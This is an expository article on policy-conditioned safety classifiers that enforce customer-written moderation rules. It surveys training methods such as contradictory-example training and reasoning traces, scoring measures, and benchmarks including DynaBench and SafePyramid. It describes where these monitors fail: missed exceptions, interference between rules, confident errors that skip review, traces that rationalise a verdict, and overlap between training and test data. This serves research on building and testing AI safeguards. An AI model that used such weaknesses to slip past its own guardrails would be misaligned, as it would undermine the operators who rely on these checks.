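# Customer-written safety policies and how faithfully classifiers enforce them

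## What a customer-written policy is and how a classifier applies it

A safety classifier, which engineers also call a guard model or guardrail, is a program that reads a piece of content and decides whether it breaks a set of rules. Its decision on one item is the verdict. Companies that run chatbots usually use a classifier to check both the user's message before the chatbot answers and the draft answer before the user sees it. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta introduced an early classifier built on a large language model and treated these checks as separate tasks. They argued that the risks differ because users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly supply it.

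Forums and social media platforms run classifiers on posts either before or after they appear. A classifier that must clear every post before it appears has to be very fast, which limits its accuracy. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoPE* that a classifier that runs afterwards lets harmful posts circulate for a while. In either case, the operator's own software receives the result and may delete the post, hide it or send it to a human reviewer.

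### Fixed taxonomies and supplied policies

Traditional safety classifiers learn their rules in training. The developer draws up a fixed taxonomy (a list of harm categories), labels thousands of examples as safe or unsafe, and trains a model to tell the two groups apart. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It infers the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common, so the developer must retrain the classifier to change the policy.

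This does not work for every customer, because customers want to block different things. A children's video service may want to block a surgical photograph that a medical school needs. A forum for security researchers exists partly to discuss attack code, which a general-purpose classifier is likely to flag. A bank worries about a chatbot that promises a return on an investment or leaves out a disclaimer, though neither would count as harmful under an ordinary list of harms. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, give the example of a hiring chatbot that must not discriminate, and note that such rules change faster than developers can retrain. Developers of fixed taxonomies also disagree with each other. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found inconsistent safety policies across public test sets and guard models, and introduced a "Controversial" label for items whose classification reasonably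 depends on context.

A policy-conditioned classifier receives a written policy and a piece of content with each request, and decides whether the content breaks that policy. A customer-written policy is a set of rules in ordinary language, written by the organisation that uses the classifier rather than by its developer. The customer can change what the classifier blocks by editing the text. However, OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than its own policy-reading model, which is also slow and expensive to run. Internally, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for the slower model to review.

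Classifiers moved from fixed taxonomies to customer-written policies gradually. Llama Guard, released in December 2023, is usually considered a fixed-taxonomy model because it was trained on six harm categories, but users could already edit the taxonomy in its prompt, the text the model receives. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) explains that this design lets users exempt a category, but structural changes require retraining. Two months after Llama Guard, *ShieldLM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presented a model that accepted a list of the user's own rules. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) named the practice of putting a platform's written policy into a general language model's prompt. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in two sizes and with downloadable weights. In 2026, policy-conditioned models multiplied and moved beyond text posts. Ant Group's *SingGuard*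 (2026) judges images and text together, *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) judges the actions of AI agents, and *Jev-Guard* (2026) first selects the applicable policy from a tree that the customer can edit. Speed also improved. PolicyLM-1.7B, a small model introduced that October in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026), scores content against several categories of a customer's policy fast enough for live chat.

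### What goes in and what comes out

A policy for one of these models looks much like a manual for human moderators. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends four parts: instructions on how to answer, definitions of key terms, criteria for violating and permitted content, and short examples of borderline cases. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict. Policies of 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) worked best in early testing, although the model can handle about 10,000.

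Platforms' own rules are far longer. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counted 3,014 words in the rules of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. A customer that follows the guide therefore has to condense its own rules first, and each cut may remove a qualifier that would have settled a borderline case.

The task has a simple formal statement. Write the content as x and the policy as a set of K rules, P = {r1, ..., rK}. The classifier computes

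f(x, P) → (y, V)

where y is the verdict, safe or unsafe, and V is the violated-rule set, the complete list of rules in P that x breaks. V is empty when the verdict is safe. Li and colleagues define the task this way. Other developers ask for less: *SingGuard* returns a verdict and a single triggered rule, and many systems return only y. Some models also write a reasoning trace, the text that leads up to the verdict.

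Under this definition "safe" means only that the content breaks no rule in P. The specification of *SingGuard* is explicit on this: the model may label a risk safe if no active rule covers it, and it must enforce a rule that the customer has just added. (A baseline limit, which no customer may lift, is a separate matter.)

Suppose the security forum writes three rules:

1. Posts must not contain working code that exploits a software flaw.
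2. Exception: rule 1 does not apply if the software's maker has released a fix and the post links to the maker's notice.
3. Posts must not name an organisation whose systems still have the flaw.

A member posts a working script that exploits a flaw in a brand of router. The post links to the maker's notice of a fix and mentions that the town library has not installed the fix. Rule 1 matches because the script works. Before recording a violation, the classifier has to check both conditions of the exception in rule 2. A fix exists and the post links to the notice, so the exception waives rule 1. The mention of the library breaks rule 3, so the correct output is "unsafe" with V = {3}.

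Small edits to the post change the answer. Without the sentence about the library, V is empty and the post is safe, even with the script. With the library but without the link, V = {1, 3}. A classifier with a fixed category for hacking would probably flag all three versions. A policy-conditioned classifier that overlooked the exception would correctly call the original post unsafe, but it would also wrongly cite rule 1, and the forum would tell the member to take down code that its own rules allow.

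Exceptions can be harder to apply than this one. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user's deadline triggers an exception that lifts a privacy rule but adds a duty. The chatbot must tell the user to stop compiling data until lawyers have cleared it. It doesn't, so it breaks the exception rule. The same case includes a conditional rule, which adds a requirement in stated circumstances. Once the user asks about including location data for research, the chatbot must require written consent, and an otherwise compliant answer that leaves this out is a violation.

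### Scoring the verdicts

Four measures recur in the research. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true violations. Recall is the share of true violations that the classifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is closer to the lower of the two. Exact match is the share of items for which the classifier judged every rule correctly.

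The table uses invented numbers for 100 posts, of which 50 break at least one of the forum's rules. Classifier A makes a fair attempt at the task. Classifier B flags every post and always cites rule 1.

| | Posts flagged | True violations among them | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Classifier B | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

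Classifiers A and B have similar F1 scores, but A is fully correct on 55 posts and B on only 10. A correctly passes 30 permitted posts and identifies exactly the right rules for 25 of the 40 violations it catches. B is fully correct only on the posts that break rule 1 and nothing else. To distinguish correct rule selection from indiscriminate flagging, *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) reports both how often models detect a violation of Facebook's hate-speech policy and how often they identify the right rule.

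F1 also doesn't show whether a system wrongly flags posts or misses violations. On a random sample of posts, Majumdar and colleagues measured a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12 for Bluesky's deployed moderation system, which gives an F1 of 0.22. Everything the system flagged was a true violation, but it missed nearly nine violations in ten. A platform worried about wrongful removals might accept that result, but a children's service could not.

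Exact-match figures from different tests are not comparable. Mazzoni and Failla ask the model to name the one rule the content breaks, or to say that it breaks none. OpenAI puts several policies into the prompt and counts an item as correct only if the model judges it correctly under all of them. In SafePyramid, a policy has between 16 and 33 rules on average, depending on the difficulty level, and a conversation typically breaks five to seven of them. A score of 50% there would be much harder to reach than the same score on a test with one rule to find.

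### Good scores without reading the policy

Most policies forbid threats, fraud and sexual exploitation, which language models have already learned to treat as harmful. A classifier that ignores the policy therefore labels such content the same way as one that follows it, so a test containing only these harms cannot show whether a classifier follows the policy.

Including the relevant policy in the prompt made little or no difference in two studies. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on a dataset that OpenAI had labelled under its own categories. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The model scored 0.837 with Meta's categories in the prompt and 0.847 with OpenAI's. In a pilot study for ShieldLM, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 judged about 1,800 exchanges with 65.1% accuracy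 whether or not the prompt described the policy. They attributed this partly to the description, which was coarse and so gave even a faithful classifier little to follow. Of 50 items on which GPT-4 and the human labels disagreed, they judged 42% to be controversial cases that needed a finer standard.

Advertising rules show the effect of the written policy more clearly, because some of them are specific to one company. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed one section at a time from an expert-written advertising policy and left the others in place. Removing the misrepresentation section lowered F1 only slightly, from 0.740 to 0.714. Removing the financial claims section, which relied on the company's own compliance language and disclaimer patterns, lowered it from 0.833 to 0.500. F1 fell by 0.127 for exploitative advertisements and by 0.179 for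 offensive ones. The written text therefore mattered most for rules the model could not have inferred, like the bank's, but it also mattered for harms that seem familiar.

Faithfulness is the degree to which verdicts follow from the supplied policy and not from what the model learned to consider harmful. To measure it, a test needs items on which the two disagree. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, built one at eBay. They first asked two general-purpose models to remove or allow 500 items with no policy at all, which revealed each model's default. Then they supplied a stricter or a more permissive policy and looked only at the items where, by their account, default and policy conflicted. Their measure is the share of those items on which the decision changed:

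override success rate = decisions that changed ÷ items in conflict

On medical misinformation, Llama-3.1-8B changed its decision to match the permissive policy in 69.4% of conflicts, but to match the strict one in only 10.2%. The second figure probably overstates how much the model resists the strict policy. For every model and subject, the two groups of "conflicts" add up to the whole test set, so the strict group seems to contain everything the model allowed by default. That would include well-supported medical claims that the strict policy also allows, so the model would be right to keep its decision on them.

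The ShieldLM data avoid this problem because human annotators wrote two opposed rules for each disputed response: a strict one that makes it unsafe and a loose one that makes it safe. This tests steerability, the degree to which verdicts change correctly when the policy changes. A classifier that ignored the rules would give the same verdict both times and be right once, so its success rates on the two kinds of rule would add up to 100%. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed the loose rules in 87.1% of cases and the strict rules in 50.0%. The total is above 100%, so the rules did affect its verdicts. ShieldLM, which was trained on pairs of this kind, reached 88.6% on the loose rules and 93.4% on the strict ones, but it had an advantage because its test items came from the same annotation project as its training data.

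## How classifiers are trained to follow policies they have not seen

Almost all public information about training policy-conditioned classifiers comes from the organisations that build them. Their papers are the best source on how the designs work but a weaker source on accuracy, because the same team usually writes the training policies, chooses the test and reports the score.

A developer cannot train a classifier on a policy that a customer has yet to write, so the training has to teach it to read the rules, read the post and compare the two. Ordinary labelled data do not teach this, because if every post has a single label, a model can get all the answers right by learning which posts look harmful, without using the policy.

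### Contradictory Example Training

Chakrabarti and colleagues designed CoPE, a nine-billion-parameter model from the company Zentropi, to prevent that shortcut. They call their training method Contradictory Example Training. Each training item consists of a policy, a post and a label, and the same post also appears with other policies that give it the opposite label.

Suppose a town forum receives the post "Somebody should beat up every traffic warden in this town." Policy A bans calls for violence against people because of their religion, nationality or occupation. Policy B is the same but leaves out occupation, so the post breaks policy A but not policy B. The table adds two more posts.

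| Post | Label under policy A | Label under policy B |
|---|---|---|
| A call to beat up every traffic warden | 1 (violation) | 0 (permitted) |
| A call to beat up the followers of a named religion | 1 | 1 |
| A complaint that traffic wardens earn too much | 0 | 0 |

A model that uses only the post can label the last two rows correctly, but it can't reliably label the first row, because the same post has different labels under different policies. A model that uses only the policy does worse still. To get all six labels right, the model has to match policy A's mention of occupation to the occupation in the first post.

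The usual training penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label, shows how strongly training pushes the model to use the policy. On the traffic warden post, a model that ignores the policy can do no better than p = 0.5 each time, for an average penalty of 0.69, while a model that uses the policy can bring the penalty close to zero. More generally, if a post violates a share q of the policies it appears under, a model that reads only the post can be right at most max(q, 1 − q) of the time. For a post that every policy bans, that limit is 100%, so the post teaches the model nothing about reading policies. The method therefore needs borderline posts, and Chakrabarti and colleagues picked subjects in which posts range from mild to extreme.

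To build the training set, CoPE's developers wrote a moderate "seed" policy for each of seven harm areas, with many prohibitions and many exceptions. They made four more versions of each, from very permissive to very strict, by adding or removing prohibitions and exceptions, and they reworded each version so that it shared little phrasing with the others. In some areas they also deleted single definitions, such as one protected group, and left the rest of the text unchanged, which brought those areas to about 15 to 25 policies each. A labelling tool based on GPT-4 applied the policies to the same pool of posts, and people reviewed the items on which its labels differed. The developers then fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on the combined set. CoPE takes one policy and one text and outputs a single token, 1 or 0, in under 200 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

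If the policies differed only in strictness, a model could label most posts correctly without attending to individual clauses, by estimating how strict the policy is and how nasty the post is and comparing the two. Removing one protected group from an otherwise identical policy defeats this strategy, as in the traffic warden example, but the team made such deletions for only some of the seven areas.

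The method also depends on clear policies. If a rule bans "offensive content", a model can do well by relying on its general sense of what is offensive. Chakrabarti and colleagues used a procedure called Binocular Labeling to keep only policies that gave nearly the same labels in two different wordings. They also left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. Many customers need such rules. A bank that bans misleading promises about returns, for example, would need CoPE to make a kind of judgement that was left out of its training.

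### CoPE's scores in seven harm areas

Chakrabarti and colleagues held back some posts and policy variations for evaluation. They describe a test across seven harm areas but report results for five. In those five, CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model. The widest gap was in harassment, where GPT-4o had no false positives but missed 83% of violations.

Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the documentation for its second-generation model, published figures for all seven areas in May 2026. It covers the original model, now called CoPE-A, the new model, CoPE-B, and Gemma 4, the general model that Zentropi turned into CoPE-B. Gemma 4 was tested without any policy training. All the figures in the table are F1 scores, and the 2026 test used revised labels.

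| Harm area | CoPE-A (2025 test) | GPT-4o (2025 test) | CoPE-A (2026 test) | Gemma 4, no policy training (2026 test) | CoPE-B (2026 test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Toxic speech | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Harassment | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
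| Violence | – | – | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Drugs | – | – | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

CoPE-A's score fell by 0.13 for toxic speech and 0.10 for hate speech between the two tests, but rose by 0.06 for sexual content. Both tests used the same released model, so the tests must account for the changes. CoPE-A led GPT-4o on hate speech by only 0.04, less than the 0.10 drop caused by changing the test.

The comparison between Gemma 4 and CoPE-B comes closest to isolating the effect of training. Training raised average F1 from 0.76 to 0.81. F1 rose by 0.15 for toxic speech and 0.12 for violence, but fell by 0.06 for sexual content and 0.05 for drugs. Zentropi's toxicity policy, unusually, covers only incivility towards other people in the conversation, so a general model that flags any rude post will get many of these items wrong. Gemma 4 caught every violation, but with a precision of only 0.48. This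 pattern is what one would expect if training taught the model either to read definitions or to predict how Zentropi tends to label posts, and the scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The 2025 evaluation included one dataset from outside the company, a public hate-speech collection called Ethos. CoPE-A and GPT-4o both scored 0.84 on it, while two fixed-taxonomy classifiers, LlamaGuard3-8B and ShieldGemma-9B, scored 0.83 and 0.82. CoPE-A handled a definition of hate speech that its developers had not written, but so did models with a built-in definition. Testing on a single conventional policy gives a model that reads policies little chance to outperform fixed-taxonomy classifiers.

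### Writing a trace before the verdict

CoPE answers immediately, while reasoning models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard write a reasoning trace first. This takes longer because a language model generates text one token at a time. Zentropi says reasoning can add up to thousands of tokens per decision.

Ant Group's *SingGuard* gives the most detailed public account of how to train such a model. Its training set contains about 2.5 million text items and 600,000 items with images, and more than a million of these include a trace. Like CoPE, *SingGuard* trains the model on the same content under edited policies. The edits widen or narrow a rule, add an exemption, require stronger evidence or change which rule takes priority, and the team relabels the content after each edit. Some items include the whole policy, some a few rules and some a single rule that may be irrelevant, so the model cannot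 rely on the length or order of the list.

The traces follow a fixed pattern. The model summarises the content, marks each rule as hit, not hit or not applicable, and combines the marks into a verdict. In the first stage of training, the model imitates traces of this kind written by a larger model. In the second stage it writes several answers to the same item and receives a reward for each:

R = 0.8 × (verdict correct) + 0.2 × (rule correct)

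The algorithm bases each update on how a reward compares with the others in its group, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0.8 and 0, and the third has the right verdict but names the wrong rule. The mean is 0.7, so the third answer is above average and becomes slightly more likely. If the other three had all earned 1, it would have become less likely. The model therefore learns to name the right rule mainly on items where it already gets the verdict right. On harder items, training can reinforce answers that correctly remove a post but give the wrong explanation, which a forum would pass on to the member whose post was removed.

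The reward depends only on the final answer, so this stage of training does nothing directly to make the trace an accurate account of how the model reached its verdict. An operator can still use the trace to find the clause that the model claims to have applied. *SingGuard* addresses a related problem. Each output opens with a quick "safe" or "unsafe", and after the first stage the trace tended to justify that word instead of checking it. The second-stage update therefore excluded the opening word, so that the reward would train the model only on the text after it.

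SingGuard can also run without the trace. On a test with changed policies, this fast mode was right in 72.0% of cases and took 0.43 seconds per item. The slow mode, which always writes a trace, was right in 74.2% and took 7.28 seconds, 17 times as long for about two more correct verdicts per hundred. A hybrid mode, which writes a trace only when the model has low confidence in its opening word, reached 73.8% in 0.67 seconds. The hybrid mode works well only if low confidence reliably signals a likely mistake. On a customer's unusual rule, the model may well be confident and wrong, and the hybrid mode would then skip the trace that might have corrected the mistake. The developers acknowledge that the confidence signal may be less reliable on unfamiliar material.

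NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 offers a similar choice in a smaller model. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model that reads a user's message, an optional image, the chatbot's answer and a customer's policy. A switch in the prompt turns the reasoning trace on or off. The model is trained purely by imitation, learning to reproduce the correct labels and, for reasoning examples, a shortened trace from a much larger model. Most of its training with supplied policies comes from a dataset about keeping chatbots on topic in fields such as healthcare and finance. Without a trace, it takes about 33 milliseconds to judge a text under a custom policy.

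Turning on the trace raised F1 in five of the nine custom-policy settings that Singh and colleagues tested, lowered it in three and left it unchanged in one. F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.83 for a game developer's policy but fell from 0.86 to 0.73 for a film studio's. The average was 0.85 with and without the trace, and the team recommends using it for audits and policy reviews rather than to raise accuracy.

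Zentropi's figures show a similar pattern for OpenAI's general gpt-oss models at two levels of reasoning effort. The 20-billion-parameter version averaged 0.72 at both levels, and the 120-billion version rose from 0.73 at low effort to 0.75 at the default. None of these comparisons focuses on policies with nested exceptions, where working step by step should help most. For everyday moderation, though, a reasoning trace seems to add little accuracy for the extra computation it requires.

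### One question, one number

Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, went in the opposite direction and reduced the task to a single yes-or-no question. Their three-billion-parameter model takes a short instruction that sets how strict to be, a question such as "Does this content promote violence?" and the content itself, which may include an image. It writes nothing. The developers read off the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no", z_yes and z_no, and convert them to a number between 0 and 1:

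s = exp(z_yes) ÷ (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

By default, a score of 0.5 or more counts as a violation. An operator can change this threshold, so a children's service could flag everything above 0.3 and accept more false alarms. The classifier has to read the input once for each question.

Training rewards the correct "yes" or "no", so what the classifier learns depends on how questions are paired with texts. Most of the 54.1 million examples come from public datasets that the team recast as questions. Another 4.4 million come from a language model that rewrote harmless texts to violate one category but not a closely related one. Each rewritten text appears twice, once with a question about the category it violates (answer yes) and once with a question about the related category (answer no). For instance, a text that describes a beating would get a "no" when the question is about kidnapping.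 Both categories are harmful, so a classifier that said "yes" to anything harmful would get half of these questions wrong. This training varies which harm the question is about, unlike CoPE's, which varies how much a policy forbids.

Calvi and colleagues also measured what each part of the training contributed. On a set of custom categories, the base model never answered "yes", so its F1 was zero. Training on the public data raised F1 to 61.1%, with 90.8% precision and 46.0% recall. Adding the rewritten texts raised F1 to 84.4%, as recall rose to 95.0% and precision fell to 75.9%. The model had evidently learned from the public data to recognise harms, but not to match them to an unfamiliar description. Averaging the weights of several trained versions brought F1 to 88.7%.

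However, a single question covers much less than a policy does. To enforce its three rules with a single-question scorer, the security forum would have to ask separately about the exploit code, the fix, the link to the maker's notice and the named organisation. Its own software would then apply the rule "code, unless fix and link". Anyone can inspect this logic, but the customer has to maintain a small program alongside the text, and an error in any of the four answers can produce a wrong verdict.

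### Answering many questions in one pass

Platforms usually have more than one policy, and checking a post against ten policies with CoPE or Shieldstral takes ten calls. If each policy has 500 tokens and the post has 100, those calls process 10 × (500 + 100) = 6,000 tokens. Putting all ten policies into one prompt reduces this only to 5,100, because the policies make up most of the text. Storing the model's processed version of the policies and reusing it for every post reduces the count further. Ten separate calls then process only 1,000 new tokens per post, and one combined call processes 100.

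Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) announced a model of this kind in October. CoPE-B-S1 takes a post and many policy questions and answers each question. The answers come directly from the model's processing of the prompt, so it generates no text. Zentropi's serving software stores the policy text for reuse, which suits platforms that apply the same long rulebook to millions of posts.

When a classifier checks a post against several policies at once, its answers can influence one another. A model that writes its answers in sequence predicts each one partly from those before it. Once it has written that a post is hateful, it is more likely to answer "yes" for harassment too, whether or not the harassment policy covers the post. Models that write nothing can have a similar problem, because the questions are in the same prompt and the model's processing of one can draw on another. A customer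 who adds a rule about spam might therefore change some verdicts on threats without editing the rule on threats.

Zentropi says that it trained CoPE-B-S1 to keep the answers independent. It also advises customers to rerun uncertain decisions separately before taking a sensitive action, which suggests that some influence remains. *SingGuard* offers a different remedy for its fast mode, in which the model reads the content once for all the rules but cannot refer to one rule while judging another. Unrelated policies should not affect each other, but an exception must affect the rule it waives, so full isolation can cause errors. If the forum's model judges the ban on exploit code without seeing the exception, it will report a violation for a permitted post. A customer using either approach would be wise to keep each rule and its exceptions in one question.

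*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with only 0.3 billion parameters that places a list of tasks and labels before the text. The model processes each word in the input using all the words before and after it, so its representation of "violence" depends on both the post and the other labels in the list. A small scoring network then turns each label's representation into a probability. The team trained the model to predict the correct labels in a public safety dataset, which they extended with harm categories and attack types assigned by GPT-4.1.

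The answers interact again after the model has finished, when a fixed rule changes the general safety verdict from "safe" to "unsafe" if the model also detected a specific harm. Zaratiana and colleagues found that, on users' prompts, this override raised F1 by 3.2 points on HarmBench, which consists of attacks, and lowered it by 4.0 points on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which has more borderline content. On average, it raised F1 by 0.7 points. Because the override can only add flags, it helps when most of the content is harmful but hurts when much of it is ambiguous.

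GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds on a short input, compared with 426 for Qwen3Guard-8B, which writes its answer as text. Size explains only part of the gap. ShieldGemma-27B is more than three times as large as Qwen3Guard-8B but took 85 milliseconds, because it produces a single word. However, GLiGuard is only partly a policy-conditioned classifier. Customers can choose among its four tasks, 14 harm categories and 11 attack types, but these do not include the bank's rule about disclaimers. The team left tests of other label schemes to future work.

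### Shared origins of training and test policies

When developers say that a model follows unseen policies, the policies are usually new texts from the same kind of source as the training policies. Zentropi states that CoPE-B's training and test sets share no posts or policy texts, but both sets come from one internal dataset and cover the same seven harm areas. SingGuard's test of changed policies uses the same kinds of policy change as its training data, and language models proposed the rules for both.

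Calvi and colleagues took more care than most to separate their test from the training data. They wrote test categories with different names and boundaries, and used different language models to write and check the items. But ten of the twelve top-level groups roughly match training categories, and the test items use the same technique of contrasting neighbouring harms. The ranking also depends on the test. On their test, gpt-oss-safeguard came first with an F1 of 94.1%, but on Zentropi's it averaged 0.75 and finished behind both generations of CoPE.

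An experiment by university and defence researchers in Australia shows how much a shared origin can matter. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, on 1,000 safety cases, rewriting each in several forms, including a prompt, a conversation and a record of an AI agent's actions. This training set contained no customer-style policies. In a further run, the researchers added policies and measured the difference on three benchmarks. PolicyGuardBench tests whether a model can tell if an agent's actions broke a supplied policy. DynaBench, which accompanies a guard model called DynaGuard, tests the same for conversations. ATBench tests agent safety without a supplied policy.

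| F1 (%) | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.26 | 56.67 | 9.83 |
| UniGuard, no policies in training | 64.78 | 74.93 | 66.40 |
| UniGuard, policies added | 70.26 | 75.32 | 66.54 |

The added policies raised the PolicyGuardBench score by 5.5 points and the ATBench and DynaBench scores by less than half a point each. Pham and colleagues say this is likely because they took the policies from PolicyGuardBench's own training portion. ATBench supplies no policy, so a gain there was unlikely. DynaBench is the more informative comparison, and it shows that training on one collection of policies hardly helped with another. Policy training may still help in other settings, since the experiment used only one small model and one source of policies and did not include the contradictory labels that CoPE relies on.

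The earlier step in the table is a reason for caution about the benchmarks. UniGuard gained 60 points on PolicyGuardBench before it had trained on any policies of this kind. The starting model's F1 of 4.26 suggests that it flagged almost nothing in the unfamiliar agent records, so much of the gain may have come from learning to handle the format and to flag more often. A developer who reported only the first and last rows could present the rise from 4 to 70 as progress in following policies, even though over nine-tenths of it came before that training.

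## Benchmarks that score classifiers on many written rules

Developers usually test a classifier on one short policy and one verdict at a time, but a company's rulebook may contain dozens of rules, some of which change how others apply. Since 2025, researchers have built benchmarks (fixed sets of items with reference answers) for policies of this size. Classifiers that do well on short policies make many more mistakes on these benchmarks.

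### DynaBench and its company rules

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the DynaBench benchmark together with the DynaGuard models. The team, from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One, drew the benchmark's rules mostly from business. One rule forbids discounts, another allows returns only for orders placed in the last 60 days, and a third requires the user's consent before a tool writes to a database. The test set has 543 conversations between users and company chatbots. The median policy has ten rules and the longest has 91, but the classifier only has to decide whether the chatbot broke any of them.

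GPT-4o labeled the much larger training set by judging each conversation against one rule at a time, and a conversation that broke any rule was labeled a violation. General models are most reliable on single rules, so this method produced usable labels even though the same models are less reliable when given the full policy. Human annotators agreed with 92.6% of the labels on 743 of the harder training items. They checked only 25 test items and agreed with the labels on 24.

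The eight-billion-parameter DynaGuard reached an F1 of 73.1% on DynaBench, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini, 60.7% for Qwen3-8B without further training and 13.1% for Llama Guard 3. DynaBench's training and test policies share no rules. In a smaller experiment, training Qwen3-4B on ordinary safety data raised its F1 on DynaBench only from 26.7% to 33.3%, while DynaBench's own training data raised it to 75.4%, which suggests that learning to recognise harm teaches a model little about applying a company's rules.

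The later SafePyramid paper (Zhang et al.) argues that DynaBench rules such as "Never use emojis" test general instruction following more than safety. The objection has merit, because a model can enforce an emoji ban without overriding what it learned about harm in training, whereas a policy for a medical school or a security forum would require that. But no model could guess that emojis are banned, so a correct verdict is good evidence that it used the policy. Some DynaBench policies also do conflict with ordinary safety training, such as those that allow anatomical terms in a medical setting. And a bank that worries about missing disclaimers needs the skill DynaBench measures, even if that skill is general instruction following.

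High scores on DynaBench do not carry over well to other tests. Feng and colleagues ran DynaGuard on AdaptiveSafety, their own test of AI agents' actions. Its policies have between one and 100 rules, and half of its items are violations. DynaGuard-8B was right on 80.1% of DynaBench items but only 64.1% of AdaptiveSafety items. Feng and colleagues' own four-billion-parameter model, AdaGuard, scored 71.8% on DynaBench and 89.3% on AdaptiveSafety. Some of the difference must come from the material, since DynaBench uses chats and AdaptiveSafety uses records of tool use, but each model did better on the test its own developers built.

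### SafePyramid's three levels

SafePyramid, which ByteDance and the University of Melbourne released in June 2026, requires the classifier to return every violated rule. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including privacy, fraud and defamation. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, for a total of 3,000 policies with 61,699 distinct rules.

In one of the conversations, a startup founder wants to store voice recordings from a smart home device without asking customers for consent each time. The chatbot keeps recommending a lawyer but also supplies a database design, a code snippet and a list of steps. At the first level, L0, the policy has 17 separate rules. Nine are decisive, which means the conversation contains enough evidence to settle them. The other eight are distractors, rules on the same topic that nothing in the conversation triggers.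 Rule 17 forbids outlining steps for collecting sensitive voice data without prompting the user. The chatbot breaks this rule and five others.

The L1 policy keeps these rules and adds six exceptions and seven conditional rules. Rule 18 waives rule 17 if the user says that the recordings will include children and the chatbot acknowledges the risk. The chatbot may then give the steps, but it must also describe a way to verify parents' consent. The chatbot doesn't describe one, so the correct answer lists rule 18 as violated instead of rule 17. In total, the L1 answer includes only three of the six L0 violations, plus four new ones.

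At L2, the policy uses an invented regulatory framework with its own vocabulary. The voice-recording conversation falls under the "Operational Guidance Containment Protocol", which places a dialogue in "Contested Standing" when the user claims an exemption and the chatbot does not start a set procedure to verify it. The chatbot must not issue "Deployment-Ready Material", such as code, until it has completed that procedure. Knowledge of real privacy law helps little here, so the classifier has to work from the policy's definitions.

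Zhang and colleagues tested ten general models, each at its highest reasoning setting, and five guard models. Three of the guard models can give only one verdict, so the researchers showed them one rule at a time and combined the answers. They also tried this method with GPT-5.5 and both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard. The table shows exact match for some of these models.

| Exact match (%) | L0 | L1 | L2 |
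|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B, one rule at a time | 26.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
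| ShieldLM-14B, one rule at a time | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Zhang and colleagues call GPT-5.5 the best model because it leads on their main score, which gives partial credit for near misses. On exact match, Claude Opus 4.7 is ahead at L0 and L2, and the two models' averages differ by only 0.1 points.

### From exact match to accuracy per rule

A score of 12.9% sounds like near-total failure, but exact match is very sensitive to the length of the policy. Suppose a classifier judges each rule correctly with probability p and its errors are independent. For a policy with K rules,

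exact match = p^K, so p = (exact match)^(1/K)

A classifier that is right on 96% of rules would get every rule right in 52% of policies with 16 rules, but in only 26% of policies with 33. The next table applies the formula to the SafePyramid results. Most rules in each policy are not broken, so a classifier that never flags anything would still get most of them right. The last row shows that share.

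| | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rules per policy | 16.1 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.5, implied accuracy per rule | 96.2% | 96.4% | 94.0% |
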